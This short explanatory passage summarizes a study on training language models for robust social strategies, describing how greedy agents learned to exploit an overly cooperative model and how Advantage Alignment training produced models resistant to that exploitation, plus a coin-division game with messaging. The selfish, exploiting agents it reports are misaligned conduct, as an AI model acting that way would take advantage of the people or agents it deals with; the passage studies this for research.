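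A selfish partner can also exploit a model that always cooperates. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* found that greedy agents could learn to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, because it was too cooperative. The researchers trained models with Advantage Alignment, which makes concern for a partner conditional, and often had them play earlier versions of themselves as well as the current one. A fixed copy of one of these models then resisted exploitation, even by a new selfish learner trained specifically against it.

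After training, such a model acts only on what it can observe. In another of the study's games, two players divide a set of coins. Each player's hand in rock-paper-scissors determines how much it values the coins, and neither can see the other's hand before they divide them. The players can exchange messages first, so a fixed model can respond to a change in its partner's values if the partner reports them honestly.
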